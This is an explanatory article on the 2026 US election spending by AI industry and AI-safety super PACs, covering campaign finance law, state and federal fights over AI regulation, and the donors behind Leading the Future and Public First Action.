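# AI super PACs and the politics of AI safety in the 2026 US elections

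## Why did the fight over AI rules move into US elections?

Artificial intelligence became an issue with its own campaign funding in the United States in August 2025, when technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes state regulation of AI and the lawmakers who write it. Groups that want stronger safety rules, funded largely by the AI company Anthropic and people connected to it, responded within months. By November 2026, committees devoted to AI had spent about $79 million on races for Congress.

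Both camps draw on money from the AI industry, but they disagree about what the developers of the most capable AI systems should have to do and which level of government should decide. The industry-backed camp favors light rules and one federal standard in place of many state ones. The safety-aligned camp favors stronger safeguards and has defended the states' power to adopt them as long as Congress doesn't adopt them itself.

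The fight over AI rules moved into elections because, in 2025, the Trump administration withdrew the federal government's AI safety policy and then failed to stop the states from making their own. That left state legislators, and the members of Congress who could overrule them, as the people to win over. Since 2010, campaign finance law has let rich donors spend without limit to influence who wins those seats.

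### How unlimited money reaches a campaign

In the 2026 elections, federal law lets an individual give a candidate up to $3,500 per election and bars corporations from giving candidates money from their own treasuries, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). Donors can get around both limits by giving to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, as long as it gives nothing to candidates or parties and does not coordinate its spending with them.

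Super PACs make independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects and publishes reports of money in federal elections, defines these in *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* as communications, such as television ads or mailings, that expressly call for the election or defeat of a named candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with any candidate or party.

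Two court rulings in early 2010 made this possible. In the first case, Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer its documentary about Hillary Clinton on demand just before the 2008 primaries, but feared prosecution under the ban on corporate election spending. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on January 21, 2010. According to the FEC summary of the case, the justices accepted that government may limit political money to prevent corruption, but held that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt. They kept the ban on corporate donations to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules.

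A federal appeals court in Washington took the next step on March 26, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow's founders wanted to pool individuals' money for independent expenditures, but the law capped gifts to such a group at $5,000. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else, so the cap had no justification. A lower court had reached the opposite view. According to the FEC, it cited the close party ties of supposedly independent groups in the 2004 election and called such organizations "uniquely positioned to serve as conduits for corruption".

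That worry has persisted since the ruling, which depends on the spending really being independent. The Congressional Research Service notes that coordination is difficult to establish because regulators have to satisfy a three-part test of conduct, communications and payment. On June 30, 2026, in a case about parties rather than super PACs, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates.

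Individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees may give unlimited amounts to a super PAC. Under the rules in the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors are barred from contributing. The ban on contractors is relevant to the AI industry because several of its large companies sell to the government.

A super PAC must file regular reports with the FEC naming everyone who gives it more than $200, but it must report its spending much faster. The FEC's page on *Independent expenditures* gives the deadline as 48 hours once spending on a race reaches $10,000, and 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last weeks before the vote. A voter in late October can therefore see what a super PAC spent against a candidate two days earlier, but may have to wait until after the election to learn who paid for it if the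 money came in late.

The other kind of group involved is the 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Its main activity can be lobbying. It can also do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity, according to the IRS. It must report independent expenditures to the FEC but generally doesn't have to name its donors. A 2018 court ruling, upheld on appeal in 2020, requires some of these groups to identify people who gave for election spending. Gifts for a group's general work still don't have to be disclosed publicly, and since 2020 these nonprofits haven't had to give donors' names to the tax authorities either.

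A 501(c)(4) may give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor. Both parties do this. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* counted $197.7 million that went this way to the four main super PACs working to win the House and Senate between January 2025 and June 2026. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for fuller disclosure, writes in *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (2026) that spending by groups with hidden donors reached $1.9 billion in the 2024 elections, nearly double the previous record. He also points out that an outside group that is not an FEC-registered committee need not disclose the cost of online ads that praise or attack a candidate, as long as the ads don't mention voting or ask for contributions.

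Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4), Build American AI on the industry-backed side and Public First Action on the safety-aligned side. Neither side's finances are therefore fully public, even if donors announce their contributions.

Enforcement was weak throughout. The FEC needs four commissioners' votes for any major enforcement decision, and on April 30, 2025, it fell to three members. The reporting rules stayed in force and filings continued, but in the spring of 2026, as the AI money was arriving, the agency again told a court that it lacked a quorum.

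### Washington withdraws, and tries to take the states with it

President Biden had signed the main federal policy on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. Most of it told federal agencies what to do, such as studying how AI might help someone build biological weapons and setting up screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The important part for AI companies was a duty to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models.

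Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The revocation is a single line, item (ggg), in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists 78 Biden-era actions. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and to write an action plan within 180 days. Many accounts mistakenly credit this second order with the revocation, as did Trump himself in a later order. The administration regarded the testing requirement as overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. It revised that view in June 2026 with a new order on advanced models.

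With the federal duty gone, only state legislatures were still writing binding safety rules for frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable models. House Republicans tried to block those rules too, by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the party's large budget bill, which passed the House in May 2025. When a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, it is called preemption. This version was unusual because it put no federal AI rules in place of the state ones.

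In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, took over the ban. Budget bills of this type may contain only measures that affect spending or revenue, so he rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because their states already had AI laws they valued and because the measure put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter and softer version with Cruz. She abandoned it within about a day, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

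At around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the ban from the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed the budget into law without the ban on July 4, according to Inside Privacy.

The vote count overstates how much the senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove his own measure once it was clearly lost. Blackburn did not object to preemption itself, but she wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked the states. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, spoke of working toward a national framework in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the vote. The Senate rejected a ban on state rules that offered nothing in exchange. Companies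 that wanted preemption were heavily defeated but still had reason to hope, since a bill with some federal rules in it, or a Congress with some different members, might bring a better result.

After the ban failed, the administration proposed using federal funding as leverage against states in its AI Action Plan, which Trump released on July 23. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) highlighted the proposal to withhold AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome AI regulations". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also quoted a milder part of the passage, which says that Washington should not interfere with states that pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The passage doesn't explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, and the plan only made recommendations. In the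 autumn, Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December.

Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its central complaint is that fifty separate state regimes make compliance hard, above all for start-ups. The order set several things in motion:

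- The Attorney General was to form a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, the part not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
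- The communications and trade regulators were to look for grounds to override state laws under powers they already had.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order exempts child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI only from the bill that the advisers were to draft, although news reports often said that it spares child safety laws. The task force and the list of onerous laws have no such exemption. The order names one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", but the Commerce Department also had to list any law that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A government lawyer could argue that California's and New York's new safety laws belong on that list, since both work mainly through disclosure.

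An executive order directs the federal government's own staff and cannot repeal a state statute. A state AI law therefore stayed in force unless Congress passed a preemption law, or a court or a regulator with the proper authority set it aside. The states ended 2025 as the main source of binding rules on AI safety because Biden's order was gone, Congress had enacted nothing on the subject, and Trump could threaten to sue states or withhold grants but could not legislate.

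An investor who disliked state AI laws in the summer of 2025 could therefore hope for either a Congress willing to preempt them or state legislatures unwilling to pass more. Elections affect both outcomes. Leading the Future appeared less than two months after the Senate vote.

### What California and New York made into law

The laws at issue are more modest than the fight over them suggests, and they became more modest at each stage. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first attempt, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical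 harm", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Those changes removed a proposed state agency and most of the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller and more specialized models might be just as dangerous.

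Exactly a year later Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same computing threshold, so Newsom's objection to size as a measure was evidently not his only one. SB 53 differs mainly in what it requires. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had included yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but these were removed before the final vote, and late amendments limited the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

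New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate, followed a similar course in a shorter time. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill for six months and then negotiated weaker terms. She signed it in December, little more than a week after Trump's order, on the understanding that the legislature would pass her amendments in the new year. The amendments brought the text close to that of California's law.

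| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer has over $500 million in revenue | Developer spent over $100 million on training | Developer has over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
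| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

A duty to publish and report survived in both states, but neither law sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives the promises some weight, but the company writes the framework. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

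The complaint about a patchwork of fifty regimes is weaker for frontier developers than for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or insurance. The two states that regulated frontier developers ended up with nearly the same law because Hochul chose to copy California's, though nothing guaranteed that a third state would do the same. In hiring, lending and insurance, Colorado's law and others like it follow no common model.

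### Fairshake, the crypto precedent

The AI donors could follow a method the cryptocurrency industry had tried in 2024, when it funded a super PAC called Fairshake and two affiliates: Protect Progress, which backed Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which backed Republicans. Most of the money came from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested heavily in crypto. Fairshake and its affiliates raised more than $200 million and spent roughly $130 million of it on congressional races.

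Fairshake's first large target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. It spent about $10 million against her before the March 2024 primary, on ads that attacked her honesty and did not mention cryptocurrency. She came third. Porter had not been a leading critic of the industry, and Charles Duhigg reported in *The New Yorker* that October that the attack was meant to frighten other politicians. In the autumn the network spent about $40 million in Ohio against Senator Sherrod Brown, who was an actual obstacle because he chaired the Banking Committee, through which crypto legislation had to pass. Brown lost to Bernie Moreno, a Republican friendly to the industry. Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, and both won.

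It is doubtful that the money decided any of these races. Porter finished some 16 points short of second place, a large gap to attribute to one group's ads. Brown lost by less than four points, but Trump had carried the state by eleven and the race was one of the most expensive Senate contests ever held, so Brown may well have lost anyway. More than fifty of the candidates Fairshake backed won, but many of them were running in safe seats.

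Lawmakers were said to draw a simpler lesson, that opposing the crypto industry could draw millions of dollars in attack ads and supporting it could bring help. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators, including Gallego and Slotkin, joined most Republicans in the Senate to pass the GENIUS Act, a bill the industry badly wanted that set rules for digital currencies tied to the dollar. Fear of Fairshake is one explanation for those votes, but some of the senators also thought the currencies needed some kind of rules, and the industry had lobbied hard by ordinary means. Nobody has managed to separate these causes, but donors could decide whether to repeat the strategy without doing so. Two months after the Senate vote, Andreessen Horowitz was among the founding backers of Leading the Future, which has the same design as Fairshake, with a central super PAC and one arm for each party.

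## Who built the super PACs against state AI laws?

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, and went public later that month. Two political consultants, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run it. Vlasto comes from Democratic politics in New York, where he was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Leading the Future resembles Fairshake partly because Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025).

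In their launch announcement, reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the two men said they had more than $100 million in commitments. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand across the country in 2026. They would support candidates who shared their agenda and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections.

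The central super PAC collects the large donations but does not buy election ads. It passes money to American Mission, which registered on August 20 and backs Republicans, and to Think Big, which registered on October 15 and backs Democrats. The two groups' websites carry almost identical mission statements, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed with the FEC. A Democrat in a primary can therefore benefit from a committee that supports only Democrats but gets most of its money from an account that also pays for Republican campaigns.

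Late in the campaign, the network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favor data centers. By December 1, 2026, it had spent $2.51 million, all of it to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to a campaign finance tracker from Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics (*Building the Future*, 2026).

Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), tries to influence Congress, state legislatures and public opinion. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) cited a person familiar with the group's plans, who said when it appeared in October 2025 that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. On November 24, the network announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10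 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). At about the same time, Republican leaders were trying to attach preemption to the defense bill. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's director, said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform approach.

Build American AI can also praise or criticize candidates by name without disclosing who paid, as long as its ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", according to the news site NOTUS.

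### The case for one national framework

The network wants a single federal AI law to replace differing state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in an interview for Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) that a national framework should offer protections and foster innovation, and that this is very difficult to do "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion".

The reasoning is that a developer sells the same model in every state. If each state writes its own definitions, reporting deadlines and penalties, the developer has to satisfy all of them, and the strictest legislature may in practice set the rules for the whole country. A large company can hire lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, but a start-up with a dozen employees may not be able to, and may stay out of some states or products.

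The network's other main argument is competition with China. In the launch announcement, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and the people who support those policies. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote at the time that without the right policies the United States risked ceding the future of AI, along with economic strength and national security. The network also argues that AI will create jobs and that delaying it would keep workers from benefiting.

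These arguments don't all support the same law. A strict federal statute would end the patchwork, but it would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones as much as a strict state statute would. A light state law would add to the patchwork but do little to help China. The network needs both arguments because it wants rules that are national and light.

Neither argument is strong against the safety laws that California and New York adopted. The two laws are nearly identical, and their heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford to publish a safety plan. The argument about China is stronger against a bill like SB 1047, which could have kept a new model off the market.

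The network accepts some safeguards. Vlasto denied to CNBC in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that it opposes state laws as such, and he pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. The network supported the final version of the bill, which Governor Hochul had weakened. It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version.

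Its position on that law suggests that it can accept duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it objected to the version that would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. It agrees with the safety-aligned camp that children need protection online. In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto said in a statement published in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that they would judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". None of these statements sets out what a company should have to do before it releases a powerful model.

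NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their AI laws. The history of the network's backers gives that reading some support. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both favored the ten-year moratorium of 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, although it offered no federal rules in exchange. But the network's support for the final RAISE Act is evidence that it would accept at least a modest federal law, though weaker evidence because the governor had already signed the bill when the network endorsed it.

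### Who paid

Nearly all the money that the network's super PACs have reported comes from one venture capital firm and one married couple. These are the contributions from outside the network in its federal filings:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient and date |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, venture capital firm | $50 million | Leading the Future, $25 million each in August 2025 and February 2026 |
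| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | Leading the Future, September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | Leading the Future, September 2025 |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 | Think Big, October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | American Mission, 2025 |
| Perplexity, AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future, August 2025 |

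The firm and the Brockmans gave about 99% of the $75.85 million total. The launch announcement also named Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity as supporters, but their reported gifts add up to less than $1 million.

Leading the Future's filings list Andreessen Horowitz's money twice, which makes it easy to double-count. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 lists $25 million from the firm, then $12.5 million each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The founders' entries only attribute the firm's gift to its partners. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March does the same. In its complaint, the Campaign Legal Center listed $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder, and wrote that wealthy investors had put more than $125 million into the network. The same list totals $75.1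 million when each gift is counted once. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) counts the gifts correctly and gives a total of $75.54 million by the end of March, including bank interest.

OpenAI is not among the donors in these filings, though journalists often describe the network as linked to the company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among the AI developers and wealthy individuals who together gave more than $180 million to political groups on both sides. The documented OpenAI-linked gifts to Leading the Future came from the company's president and his wife. By the same standard, donations from OpenAI employees to safety-aligned groups are not donations from OpenAI.

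OpenAI is not entirely separate from its president's political spending, though. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, held talks with McCune before the launch. Lehane had earlier helped start Fairshake. *Wired* reported that he also advised Brockman on political spending, and that Brockman described this spending as serving OpenAI's mission. The filings don't show whether OpenAI or anyone else gave money to Build American AI.

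### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put the network's size at anything from $50 million to $140 million, sometimes for the same period. The figures measure different things:

| Total | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | August 2025 | Commitments announced at the launch |
| $125 million | January 2026 | The network's own figure for all its groups in 2025, including the nonprofit |
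| $50.3 million | January 2026 | Money that the central super PAC reported receiving in 2025 |
| $50.8 million | January 2026 | A news organization's total for the super PAC, probably with its affiliates |
| More than $140 million | April 2026 | The network's own figure for all its groups since the launch |
| $80.8 million | December 2026 | A tracker's total for the super PACs, apparently with one transfer counted twice |

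The network's launch figure was a total of pledges. By the end of 2025, donors had paid $50.1 million into the central super PAC, about half of that total. Bank interest of $210,579 brought its receipts to $50.3 million.

Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives the $50.8 million figure as the total raised by the super PAC, which is slightly more than the super PAC's own filing supports. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale's company, which went directly to the party arms. Those gifts bring outside contributions for 2025 to $50.85 million.

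On the day the super PAC filed its report, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in 2025 and still had $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS. Federal filings account for only about $51 million of the income and, by Bloomberg Government's count, $49.6 million of the cash. Leading the Future gave American Mission and Think Big $5 million each in December, but those transfers don't explain the difference because the money was already counted in its own receipts. NOTUS also reported a $5 million payment to Build American AI, which is inconsistent with the filing because the super PAC had paid out only about $1 million beyond its transfers to American Mission and Think Big.

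About $74 million of the $125 million must therefore have gone to groups that don't report to the FEC, or had not yet arrived. The cash figures suggest that much of it had not arrived. If the network had received $125 million and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million by December 31. Its three super PACs had spent less than $2 million, so Build American AI and any state committees would have had to spend more than $50 million in a few months. The advertising campaign the network announced in late November was worth $10 million.

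The April figure also suggests that the $125 million included promised money. Andreessen Horowitz gave its second $25 million on February 11, 2026. If the network already had $125 million in hand at the end of 2025, it should have been able to announce at least $150 million in April, but it said "more than $140 million". Most likely, some of the February gift had already been counted as a promise in the $125 million. The network has not published a breakdown that would confirm this.

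Donors added little or nothing to the super PAC's account after February. It ended June with $31.5 million after sending another $10 million to each party arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In December, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the technology writer Molly White, still put its fundraising at $75.1 million, equal to the sum of the gifts up to February. White's total of $80.8 million for the whole network seems to include $5 million that Leading the Future transferred to Think Big. Without it, the total is about $75.8 million, which agrees with the donor list above.

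The network's claim of more than $140 million exceeds the contributions in its federal filings by some $65 million. Build American AI may have received much of the difference. The state committee American Mission Florida does not account for it, because its only donor as of April 2026 was Leading the Future, which gave it $3 million in March.

The spending reports are a better guide to the network's weight in congressional races than any of these totals. White counted $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races, close to half of what all AI-focused super PACs spent on Congress. Reports from before the election also showed $34 million still in the network's accounts, almost as much as it spent.

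### Payments through new Delaware companies

By late October 2026, the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The legal dispute is about who received the money, rather than who donated it.

A super PAC has to tell the FEC whom it pays. In a complaint dated May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big of evading this rule by paying shell companies, which then paid the firms that did the work. By then, Think Big had sent about $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had sent more than $4.1 million, or about 94%, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

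The complaint's evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day, October 30, 2025. Both use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, neither has a website, and neither appears to have any client outside the network. Yet together they supposedly provided polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, which campaigns usually buy from separate specialists.

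Using a middleman is not illegal in itself. In a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC allowed a committee to report payments to its media firm without listing the firm's subcontractors. The FEC relied on three facts: the firm was separate from the campaign, the two had negotiated at arm's length, and the firm expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that none of these is true of Lantern and Summit Ridge.

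The FEC has penalized some committees for concealing the final recipient of a payment. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for phone calls through his media firm because he did not want voters to learn that the calling company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The media firm only passed on the money. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee, partly because they believed that committees must name subcontractors only when the middleman merely passes on the money. The Campaign Legal Center considers that view legally wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court.

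The case against the AI super PACs may therefore depend on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge do any work of their own, such as choosing and supervising subcontractors. Public records don't show whether they have any employees. Investigators could find out, but in May 2026 the FEC still lacked the four votes it needs to open an investigation. When the Campaign Legal Center filed a similar complaint against another group that month, NOTUS reported that action could take months or years.

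Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and neither super PAC appears to have publicly answered the complaint. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* offers two guesses about the motive for the secrecy. Vendors may not want the public to associate them with opposition to AI regulation, and those that work for only one party may not want to be seen in a bipartisan network. The secrecy also makes illegal coordination harder for regulators to find, because they can't see which consultants work for both a candidate and a super PAC and could carry plans between them.

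### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta built its own super PACs for state elections instead of working through Leading the Future. They were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in 2026, according to a *New York Times* report that Jenkins cites. Meta also joined with Google to create California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for races in the California legislature. Neither company answered Jenkins's request for comment. The companies themselves are the donors, so their money is easier to attribute than Brockman's.

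The $65 million was planned spending, and by August 2026 a little more than $20 million in AI money had reached state races. Most of that came from Meta and Google, according to the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that tracks the ads. The state money is separate from the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on races for Congress.

Innovation Council Action is closer to the White House. Axios reported in April 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, backs the group, and that it planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and then decide whom to help or oppose. Its arrival suggests that the administration wanted a group more loyal to the president than Leading the Future, which favors policies close to Sacks's but also supports Democrats. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Leading the Future's launch had irritated the White House.

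Innovation Council Action pledged to spend around $100 million. Its reported donors include the Winklevoss twins, who made their fortune in cryptocurrency, and people around Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Some reports call the group a super PAC, but it is a 501(c)(4), so outsiders have no filing they can use to check the donors' names or the $100 million.

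## Who funds the super PACs that favor AI safety rules?

Donors worried about catastrophic risks had tried election spending once before, in 2022, and it went badly. The super PAC Protect Our Future started that January with $10 million to help Democrats who took a long-term view of problems such as pandemics. Nearly all of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

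Bankman-Fried had given more than $23 million by June, and the group spent about $24 million in Democratic primaries. Some of it supported sitting members of Congress who won, including at least $2 million for Lucy McBath in Georgia and at least $1 million for Shontel Brown in Ohio. The group's biggest gamble was in a new House district in Oregon, where it spent at least $7 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had researched AI policy and pandemics. One of Flynn's opponents accused the super PAC of illegally coordinating with Flynn's campaign, which the super PAC denied. The campaign may have used "red-boxing", in which a candidate posts preferred messages on a public website for outside groups to copy into their ads.

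Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who won about twice as many votes. Protect Our Future was no longer active by late summer, and FTX collapsed in November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the next year, and prosecutors said he had paid for political donations with customers' deposits. Protect Our Future had campaigned on pandemics, so nobody had yet tried to win a congressional race to advance AI safety rules when Leading the Future appeared in 2025.

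### The Public First network

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The third, Public First, can support either party but has mostly passed money to the other two super PACs.

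Carson and Stewart want to protect lawmakers who support AI rules from attacks like Fairshake's on Katie Porter. In a statement published in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". In July he told CNBC that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races by November. In the end, the two party arms reported spending on just 16 candidates, although the nonprofit supported a few others through outside groups.

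By December 1, the party arms had spent $26.4 million on independent expenditures, about $11 million less than Leading the Future's network. Jobs and Democracy spent $18.49 million of this, about four-fifths of it on Alex Bores in New York (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026). The Republican arm spent the remaining $7.88 million, and its largest sum was $1.49 million on Carlos De La Cruz in Texas (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). In July, the nonprofit also announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

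### Where the money came from

Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12 that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. Carson said that month that the group had raised nearly $50 million, and by June 30 the group put its total above $80 million. About $20 million of that had arrived in the previous ten days, around the time Bores lost his primary. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February. Anthropic (2026) then announced a second $20 million contribution on July 21.

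If Public First Action's own figures are right, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the group's money by the end of June and about 40% after the July gift. Anthropic is its largest known donor, but Citation Needed's *Public First* overstates the company's share by describing the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". Outsiders can't check the $80 million figure because the group doesn't have to name its donors.

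The super PACs do have to name theirs. These are the main sources of the money that reached them, leaving out transfers among the three:

| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Public First Action, from donors it has not named | $24.3 million |
| Employees of Anthropic, including its chief executive | $3.4 million |
| Michael Cohen, AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley | $500,000 |
| Google DeepMind staff | $250,000 |
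| Todor Markov, Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry, self-employed | $75,000 |

The figures run through September for the two party arms and through June for Public First. The tracker's donor list for Jobs and Democracy omits about $1 million of the group's income. Even so, around four-fifths of the network's super PAC money came through the nonprofit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. Unlike his company's gifts, this money could fund campaigns for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). Four other Anthropic employees gave a combined $2.15 million between June 8 and 11, about two weeks before the New York primary on June 23. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900 of that.

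Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios, so most of the Anthropic employees' money probably paid for the Bores campaign. These gifts were personal, as was Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which did not come from OpenAI. But Amodei's connection to his company's political aims is as clear as Brockman's.
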